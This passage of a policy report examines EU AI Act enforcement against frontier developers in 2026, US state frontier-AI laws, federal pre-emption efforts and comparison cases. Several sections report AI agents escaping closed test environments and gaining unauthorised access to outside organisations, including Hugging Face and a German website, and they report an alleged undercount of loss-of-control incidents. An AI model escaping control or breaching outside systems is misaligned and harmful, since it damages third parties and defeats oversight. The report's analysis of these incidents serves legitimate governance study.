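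The grace period for models released before August 2025 generally runs until 2 August 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The leading companies replace their models often, which makes the grace period less important for frontier risk. Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, came out in June 2026 and has no grace period.

The AI Office has said it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", informal talks in which it checks how a company is complying. Wilson Sonsini reports that the office expected these talks to continue, and perhaps intensify, after August, and that it would keep its formal powers in reserve for concerns the talks did not resolve.

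### The requests of 24 August

The office first used Article 91 three weeks after it gained the power. It headed its letters "Simple request for information", although Mätzler, whose firm represents GPAI developers in the EU, found them less simple than the heading suggested. "Simple" is probably a technical term. In EU competition law, a company cannot be fined for ignoring a simple request, but it can be fined for a misleading answer. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a similar arrangement for these letters. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine.

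Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that officials asked how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, and how they protect the buildings and machines that hold it. Officials also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what developers do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler.

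These subjects closely match the Code's Safety and Security chapter. They include outside evaluation, which companies opposed during the drafting. This suggests that the drafters' choices had some influence on what officials thought worth checking.

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright law. Some had not published the required summary of their training data, and others had not answered the Commission's informal questions. This was the widest use of the new powers so far, and it concerned copyright, which frontier-risk experts had not made a priority.

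Virkkunen did not name any recipients. She said that the safety questions had not gone to every developer because the Commission was already in close contact with some of them. In October she told the Scientific Panel that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Those developers could include Meta, which refused to sign the Code. In its guidelines, the Commission warns non-signatories to expect more requests, but while the list of recipients stays secret, outsiders cannot tell whether refusing has had any consequences for Meta.

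### The agents that attacked outside organisations

In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations during tests. The Commission was already talking to both companies when Reuters published Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* on 31 July. The Commission could not compel them to answer until 2 August.

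Another case followed in September, when news emerged that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website. The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026), an AFP story, reports that the Commission confirmed it had received an incident report. "We have seen many losses of control recently," its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters. Until then, loss of control had been the frontier-risk experts' most speculative concern. These incidents were far smaller than the catastrophes the experts fear, but they gave officials evidence that loss of control can happen.

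OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the July incidents. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported. The German news agency dpa-AFX reported the requests on 9 October in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The Scientific Panel held its special meeting the same day and contributed its own questions.

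In November the Commission went back to both companies for more. According to Uuk, it asked:

- how many incidents there had been;
- where the EU was affected;
- how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices;
- what they knew about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

The first of these is a little worrying. Four months after the first disclosures, the regulator apparently still did not have a reliable count.

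Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). But a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies.

### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

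If the Commission opens investigations, the companies' best defence may be that the Act does not apply to the July incidents because they happened during tests. Constantin reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents.

The argument for the companies starts with Article 2(8), which excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The Act's definition of a GPAI model also leaves out models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before release. On this reading, an unreleased model is not a GPAI model, so the duties in Article 55 do not apply to it, however dangerous it is.

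To argue that developers' duties apply before release, the Commission can rely on Article 55 itself, which requires them to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their most capable models. The word "development" would add very little if the duty excluded everything before release. The duty to notify the Commission about a model can also begin before the developer has trained it. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat everything a developer does to a model after the start of its main training run as part of a single life cycle.

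Article 2(8) also excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An agent that breaks out of a closed test does not fit that definition well, so the Commission may struggle to rely on this exclusion, even though the agents reached real organisations.

Bloomberg's sources suggested a narrower case, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would argue that a company with models on the European market has a continuing duty to manage the risks of developing them, and that the escapes are evidence that the company failed to do so. It would not have to show that the tests themselves were unlawful. This case seems more promising, especially if the models in the tests were versions of ones already on sale. The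 argument would be much harder to make against a company that had released nothing in Europe.

Some scholars had already argued that the research exemption is narrower than many assume. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish models or code on platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face may be liable under the Act, despite its commitment not to interfere with science. This partly supports the view that the exemption ends when something leaves the laboratory. But the paper is about deliberate publication and aims to protect researchers from the Act, so it does not settle what happens when a model gets out by itself.

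The companies disclosed the July incidents before the Commission could fine anyone, so they could also argue that it cannot punish conduct from before it had that power. The Commission could reply that the duties had applied since August 2025 and that only the penalties were new.

No court has ruled on any of this. Whether the exemption covers all internal testing matters a great deal to frontier-risk experts, because many of the accidents they worry about could happen inside a company, before a model has any customers. If it does, the Act deals with loss of control mainly after release, and the Commission would need a new law to go further.

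### Calls for full enforcement

In November three organisations concerned with AI safety sent an open letter to the European Council, which brings together the member states' heads of government. They were The Future Society, the French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA) and Pour Demain, which had already called for a larger AI Office. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, also signed. According to Uuk, they argued that the risks changed sharply in 2026, when models such as Mythos became capable of dangerous cyberattacks and AI systems attacked European computer systems.

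The letter's signatories ask the EU to follow its information requests with its other powers where necessary, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also ask for the means to verify companies' claims about matters such as computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations. They want the EU to back Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and argue that their measures would benefit European companies.

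Verification is the more important of the two main requests. The Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer only if it finds out that the answer was misleading. That requires people who can repeat a test or check a figure for computing power, and the AI Office has few of them. Escalation also depends on this work, because an order to reduce a systemic risk requires an evaluation first.

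The letter also shows that access and influence have not given these experts control over enforcement. Nicolas Moës, the Scientific Panel's vice-chair, has led The Future Society, yet the organisation still felt it had to appeal publicly to heads of government. The appeal could mean that officials were moving too slowly, or simply that campaigners ask for more than they expect to get.

### How the Digital Services Act began

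Four months is a short time for an EU investigation. The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act (DSA), which the Commission itself enforces against the largest online platforms and search engines. X, formerly Twitter, was the first company to go through the whole enforcement process.

| Step | Digital Services Act | AI Act's rules for GPAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Commission can enforce the duties | Late August 2023 | 2 August 2026 |
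| First formal request for information | 12 October 2023, to X | 24 August 2026 |
| First formal proceedings | 18 December 2023, against X | None by 6 December 2026 |
| First fine | 5 December 2025, €120 million for X | None by 6 December 2026 |

The AI Office sent its first questions about three weeks after its powers began, whereas the DSA team took about seven. The Commission opened DSA proceedings against X a little under four months after the duties began, and the AI Office passed that point in late November. If it opens an investigation in December or January, it will have kept roughly the same pace with a smaller staff. Christoph points out that the DSA team could also draw on years of experience in competition cases, and that few independent experts are qualified to evaluate frontier models. But the AI Office had talked with developers for a year before its powers began, and it had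 several serious incidents to investigate from the start.

A law can be effective even if fines take a long time. In April 2024 the Commission opened DSA proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching videos. TikTok suspended the rewards in the EU within days. It later promised to withdraw them permanently, and the Commission made that promise legally binding in August. Article 93 of the AI Act allows a similar result for an AI model. According to Christoph, other platforms also began to take the DSA more seriously once they saw the Commission send requests and publish preliminary findings. The AI Office's requests are less likely to have that effect on other developers while it keeps the recipients and findings private.

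The X case is less encouraging because it took almost two years to go from formal proceedings to a fine. At that pace, a fine for the incidents of July 2026 would arrive around the end of 2028. By then the companies would probably have replaced the models involved several times.

American pressure could slow the process further. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, warned in Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) that the Trump administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests, as it had when the Commission acted under the EU's other digital laws. OpenAI and Anthropic are both American, so any investigation of them will show whether he is right. By December there was no sign that the pressure had stopped the Commission from asking questions, but these burdened the companies much less than a large fine or an order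 to withdraw a model would.

### What the Commission could compel

Before August, the Commission could not compel developers to give it access to their models. In May OpenAI offered the Commission access to its newest model, while Anthropic had met officials four or five times without making such an offer, according to Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access*. Later that month Commission officials arranged to visit San Francisco to learn more about Anthropic's Mythos model and ask for access to it, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Since August, a developer with a model on the European market risks a fine if it refuses access when the conditions of Article 92 are met.

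Since August the Commission has pressed companies for information they had not volunteered. It could demand answers on copyright from developers that had ignored its informal questions. It could also reject the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered and require better ones. Developers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents, even if officials have not heard about them. By contrast, the White House accord does not let American officials compel a company to answer.

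Outsiders do not know whether OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission anything important that was not in their earlier documents, or whether every company that received a request in August answered it. The replies may never become public, because the Act requires officials to protect companies' confidential information.

There is even less evidence about how companies behave. The Commission has not identified any model that a developer changed, delayed or withheld because of its questions. OpenAI and Anthropic may well have tightened their testing since July, but both had strong reasons to do so without a regulator, including embarrassment and the risk of lawsuits. Their answers to the November question about changes in safety practices, if officials publish them, could help to show whether regulation contributed. The AI Office would probably have to evaluate a model itself to find out whether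 the changes work.

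## Comparisons that separate legal form from other causes

The EU and the United States differ in more than legal form. The US changed its president and ruling party in January 2025, while Ursula von der Leyen remained head of the European Commission. Most leading developers are American, so strict US rules would restrict domestic companies, while strict EU rules would restrict mainly foreign ones. Kalish blames great-power competition for the American experts' loss of influence, and the EU is less directly involved in the race with China. Any of these differences could explain why President Trump cancelled the US rules while the EU's survived.

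In 1843 the philosopher John Stuart Mill described the method of difference. If two cases share all but one circumstance and have different outcomes, that circumstance is probably part of the cause. The EU and the US differ in far too many ways to meet this condition. Narrower comparisons come closer, because two chapters of the same law, or two policies under the same president, share most of their circumstances.

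The three explanations predict different results. If legal form decides the outcome, rules of the same form should fare alike, and statutes should outlast policies that one official can cancel. The slow-decline explanation was about Europe, but its logic applies elsewhere. If politics turns against regulation and procedure only affects how fast rules weaken, they should weaken nearly everywhere. If events matter most, rules of every form should become stricter after an alarm and looser as people forget it.

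### Two sets of duties in one law

The National Law Review reports that the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties but left its duties for general-purpose AI models, including those on systemic risk, on their original timetable. Both sets of duties are in the same regulation, and lawmakers could have changed either through the same bill, with the same votes. Legal form may help explain why neither set was repealed, but it cannot explain why the EU treated them differently.

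The official reason for the delay was that companies still lacked the technical standards they needed. The law firm Cooley reports that both industry and member states had raised serious concerns about this. Developers of GPAI models could not make the same complaint after July 2025, when the independent drafters finished the Code of Practice. The lack of standards is a good explanation for the new dates, and Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* found that the proposed timetable did not change the content of the main high-risk requirements. But it does not explain every change in the final law, which also narrowed the definition of a safety component and moved most AI in machinery to separate rules.

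The number of companies affected probably mattered too. The high-risk duties apply to companies that make or use AI for hiring, lending, medical devices and many other purposes, so every government has such companies at home. The systemic-risk duties apply to very few companies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites Epoch AI estimates from May 2026 that put three models above 10^26 operations and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Developers often keep their training figures secret, so the real number is probably higher, but it is still far smaller than the number of high-risk systems.

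Most of those few developers are also foreign. Airbus and Mercedes-Benz signed the July 2025 letter asking for a pause in both sets of duties, but neither trains frontier models, so a delay to the high-risk rules mattered more to them. Mistral was the main European company with a direct interest in weaker GPAI duties, and it signed the Code a few weeks later. However, rules that burden foreign companies can bring pressure from those companies' governments. The US government applied it, but the GPAI duties still began on time.

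Another difference is that the GPAI duties already applied when the Commission proposed the Omnibus. Companies had written safety frameworks and hired people to manage them. Postponing duties that have not begun is easier to defend than suspending ones that companies are already meeting.

Alarm about frontier AI cannot be the main reason the Commission left the GPAI duties unchanged. The Commission published its proposal in November 2025, five months before Anthropic announced Mythos, when European leaders were talking mostly about competitiveness. Mythos may have influenced the Parliament's vote in June 2026, because after April it would have been awkward for any member to propose looser rules for the most capable models.

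The experts' clearest contribution was finishing the Code. The drafters missed their May deadline and published the final text a week after the companies' letter arrived. If the drafters had needed another six months, the Commission would have faced the same argument that later delayed the high-risk rules. The Commission could have written common rules itself, but not in the three weeks that remained. The experts therefore helped protect the chapter by removing the best excuse for delay, although there is no sign that they had to defeat an attempt to cut it in the Omnibus.

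### Three state laws on frontier AI

President Trump revoked Biden's order in a day, but by December 2026 he had not managed to override three state laws on the same subject. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the general threshold in Biden's order. Their heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

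The three state laws define catastrophic risk in nearly the same way, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). They define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers harm that results from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. The states thus kept loss of control in American law, although President Trump's 2026 order left it out.

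The laws require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model summarising their assessment of catastrophic risk, and tell the state about serious incidents. Developers must report an incident within 24 hours if someone could die imminently. The laws differ mainly in their other deadlines and in how they check compliance.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
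|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Starts January 2027 | Starts January 2027; framework and audit duties in January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
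| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Illinois's auditor must be financially independent of the developer and have access to unredacted documents, and the company must publish a summary of the findings. But the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework. In Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, acknowledged that this is a weakness. A company could follow a poor framework perfectly and still release a dangerous model. The European Code requires companies to have outsiders test the model itself, with some exceptions.

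The state laws cover models used inside a company more clearly than the AI Act does. O'Melveny, another law firm, notes that large developers must regularly report to California's emergency services office on catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Illinois requires similar reports every quarter. Lawyers still disagree over whether the European duties cover a model before its release. However, Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, points out that the states' main disclosure duties also begin when a company deploys a model.

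### The experts' part in the state laws

Frontier-risk experts first sought a much stronger law in California. SB 1047, which Yoshua Bengio supported, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and imposed duties on the companies supplying computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. One of the group's leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed the bill.

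The frontier-risk experts Bengio, Markus Anderljung and Miles Brundage (a former OpenAI policy researcher) still reviewed the draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published in June. SB 53 put the report's recommendations into law, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which describes the bill as much narrower than SB 1047.

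New York's bill also became weaker before it became law. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but the final law did not include that ban. CSIS adds that a requirement for outside evaluation met fierce opposition and was dropped, and that California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it.

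CSIS found that many of the same people worked on the European and American rules. Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was a vice-chair of the Code's transparency group and co-wrote the California report. Many of the same civil society organisations took part in both efforts, some with money from the same philanthropists. The experts had lost much of their access in Washington, but they kept working in Brussels and the state capitals.

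### Federal attempts to override the states

Federal law takes priority over conflicting state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reports that SB 53 became a top target in Washington as soon as Newsom signed it. The attempts to stop the states had started before that:

- In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of President Trump's budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July.
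- In November 2025 Republican leaders tried again to find a bill that could carry such a ban, as Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported. Congress did not pass it.
- In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.
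- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In June 2026 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
- In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement arguing that federal rules already override some state AI laws.

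None of these had produced a statute by late November, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes. The December order did not seem to deter the states either. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story, quoted an expert as saying that state legislators had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025.

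The remaining federal threat is milder than the first. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding duties for AI developers on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. It would instead impose national duties on the same subjects, including independent audits, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). In November, Trahan proposed letting states keep stricter rules.

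### Why the state laws survived

The survival of these state laws is weaker evidence for the legal-form explanation than it looks, even though the comparison involves the same country, the same president who cancelled Biden's order and the same AI companies lobbying him. The president could not cancel the laws because states made them, and he could not have cancelled an executive order by California's governor either. The rules survived because the people who could repeal them still supported them. The statutes will be properly tested when a state elects a governor and legislature who dislike them.

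The Senate's vote in July 2025 is also poor evidence that procedure protects laws. The 60-vote rule does not apply to budget bills of that kind, so Republicans could have passed the ban without any Democratic votes, but nearly all of them chose not to. Many Republican governors and state legislators had opposed the ban, and some senators worried about losing state laws that protected children and musicians.

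Colorado cut back its AI law after the law's own supporters changed their minds. Its AI Act of 2024 was a state statute like the others, but it dealt with discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department went to court over it, and before any court ruled, the legislature replaced it in May 2026 with a law based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast. So American states kept their frontier laws while one of them cut back its rules on high-risk uses, which is similar to what happened within the EU's AI Act.

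The frontier laws may have survived partly because they require so little. CSIS concludes that the strictest state proposals failed, while the ones that became law mostly reflected what leading companies already did. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey, who criticised the federal government's improvised policy, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point. These examples support Foster's argument that a policy's backing can explain both its legal form and its survival.

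The dates only partly fit the explanation that alarming events lead to regulation. California and New York passed their laws in 2025, the quietest year for AI safety since ChatGPT's launch, so experts can win binding rules without a recent alarm. But both states dropped mandatory outside checks that year, while Illinois kept its audit requirement in the spring of 2026, after Mythos. The bill's sponsor in the Illinois House alluded to Mythos when the governor signed it. The House had passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators had voted against it. With only three laws to compare, the pattern could be a coincidence, and support from two of the largest developers may have mattered as much as alarm.

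It is too early to tell whether the laws have changed what companies do, since only California's is in force. When California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face, it relied on much older laws. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair competition and public nuisance. The state is seeking $2,500 for each violation of the unfair-competition law, the return of any profits, and court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices.

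California seems to have learned more about these incidents than the European Commission had. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 cases, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state had served a subpoena less than seven weeks earlier. In the same month, the Commission was still asking companies how many incidents there had been. An attorney general with ordinary investigative powers and many lawyers can apparently get answers at least as quickly as a regulator with a law written for AI.

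### Britain's institute without a statute

No law establishes the UK AI Security Institute. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created it inside a government department in November 2023, as the AI Safety Institute, and a minister could close or merge it without a vote in Parliament. Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 election and renamed it in February 2025, four months before the US government renamed the American institute.

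If legal form explained which gains lasted, the British institute should have been as vulnerable as its American counterpart, but it has done much better and has about eight times the annual budget. Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, described it as the only well-resourced institute of its kind, with the world's largest team working on the science of AI safety. It also survived the loss of interest in AI safety in early 2025, which counts against the idea that such institutes need constant alarm about AI to last.

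The test is weak because Labour was never hostile to the institute. Labour's manifesto had promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. A government that had campaigned against the institute, as President Trump had against Biden's order, could have closed it easily.

The institute's purpose did narrow when its name changed. Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer, found that the institute had removed references to "societal impacts" and "unequal outcomes" from its public materials, and argues that it now works only on security. That slightly overstates the change, because in July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions. Its staff also kept testing for dangerous capabilities. People who study bias and discrimination lost more from the change than frontier-risk experts did.

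This is the third case, after the AI Act and Colorado, in which officials weakened or dropped work on discrimination but kept work on catastrophic misuse. The three policies had different legal forms, and two other reasons seem to explain the pattern better: governments could treat weapons and cyberattacks as matters of national security, and few companies had to pay. Those reasons would also give governments grounds to keep the rules even if they cared little what frontier-risk experts think.

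### The due diligence directive

The Council of the EU gave its final approval to the AI Act on 21 May 2024 and to the corporate sustainability due diligence directive three days later. The directive required large companies to look for human rights abuses and environmental damage in their supply chains and to act on what they found. National parliaments had to turn it into their own laws, but at EU level it needed the same institutions and majorities as the AI Act.

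In February 2025 the Commission proposed to weaken the directive. The EU took less than two months to postpone it by a year, and then rewrote it. Parliament approved the new text in December 2025 and the Council approved it in February 2026.

| | As adopted in 2024 | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover |
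| First companies must comply | July 2027 | July 2029 |
| Plans to align the business with climate targets | Required | Not required |
| Common EU rule on when victims can sue | Yes | No |

The EU therefore cut back one May 2024 law before any company had to comply with it and kept the systemic-risk chapter of another. The same institutions, with mostly the same people, made both decisions. A European election in June 2024 had moved the Parliament to the right, and in November 2025 the centre-right used votes from parties further right to pass its position on the directive. But the same Parliament left the GPAI duties alone seven months later. Neither procedure nor the election can explain why the two laws fared so differently.

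The directive had weaknesses that the GPAI chapter lacked. European companies in many industries would have paid for it, and no company had yet complied. In May 2025, German Chancellor Friedrich Merz and French President Emmanuel Macron both called for its abolition. Many of the people it was meant to help worked on other continents and could not vote in Europe. The disaster that campaigners cited most often, the collapse of the Rana Plaza garment factory in Bangladesh, which killed more than 1,100 people, had happened in 2013. The directive's fate therefore fits both the slow-decline explanation and the events explanation.

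This case is also a warning about the AI Act's high-risk rules. Its duties were postponed and then cut back within a year, before they began to apply to companies. The AI Act's high-risk duties have also been postponed and do not yet apply.

### The Affordable Care Act

The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's 2010 health insurance law, comes closer to a test of what a statute can do against a hostile president. President Trump had promised to repeal it, and on his first day in office, 20 January 2017, he ordered agencies to reduce its burdens as far as the law allowed. The Act stayed in force, whereas Biden's AI order ended on 20 January 2025, when Trump cancelled it with one line of a new order.

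This supports the legal-form explanation, because the president needed Congress for one and not the other. But Republicans controlled both houses in 2017, and they used a budget bill to avoid the Senate's 60-vote requirement. The House voted to repeal the Affordable Care Act in May, 217 to 213. The last Senate version failed in July, 49 to 51, with three Republicans voting against it.

By then the law had given millions of people health insurance, including many in Republican states. Governors, hospitals and patients' groups campaigned to keep it, and official forecasts that many millions would lose cover made repeal unpopular. Foster's model describes this well, since the policy had created its own defenders. Because the policy was set in statute, opponents had to hold a public vote to repeal it, which gave those defenders six months to make legislators afraid of voting for repeal.

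Frontier-risk rules have no defenders of this kind. If the rules work, nobody notices the disasters they prevent. They also give voters no payments that Congress or the Parliament could take away. Auditors and evaluation companies may come to depend on the rules, but there are few of them. In this respect the GPAI chapter is closer to the due diligence directive than to the American health law.

The health law also lost some of its force after it survived repeal. A statute can protect a policy from sudden cancellation, but a government can still run the policy badly on purpose. In 2017 the administration cut advertising for the new insurance plans by about 90% and stopped some payments to insurers. That December, Congress reduced the penalty for going without insurance to zero.

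### The cases against the three explanations

The table includes Executive Order 14110 for comparison. Except for the AI Act's two sets of duties, the cases differ in several ways, so each judgement is rough.

| Case | What happened | Legal form | Slower decline | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: systemic-risk duties | Kept and enforceable | Fits, but the Commission did not propose a cut | Does not fit so far | Fits partly: the Commission left them alone before Mythos |
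| AI Act: high-risk duties | Postponed and narrowed | Does not fit | Fits | Fits weakly: no recent alarm about these uses |
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in a day | Fits | Fits, as the fast version | Fits: alarm had faded |
| State frontier-AI laws | Survived federal attempts to override them | Fits partly: the president had no power to cancel them | Does not fit | Mixed: two passed in a quiet year, the strictest after Mythos |
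| Colorado's AI Act | Rewritten by the state's own legislature | Does not fit | Fits | Little evidence |
| UK AI Security Institute | Kept, with a new name and narrower purpose | Does not fit | Fits partly | Does not fit: it outlasted the quiet of 2025 |
| Due diligence directive | Cut back before companies had to comply | Does not fit | Fits | Fits: the main disaster was long past |
| Affordable Care Act | Survived repeal by two votes, then weakened | Fits partly: beneficiaries also mattered | Fits partly | Little evidence |
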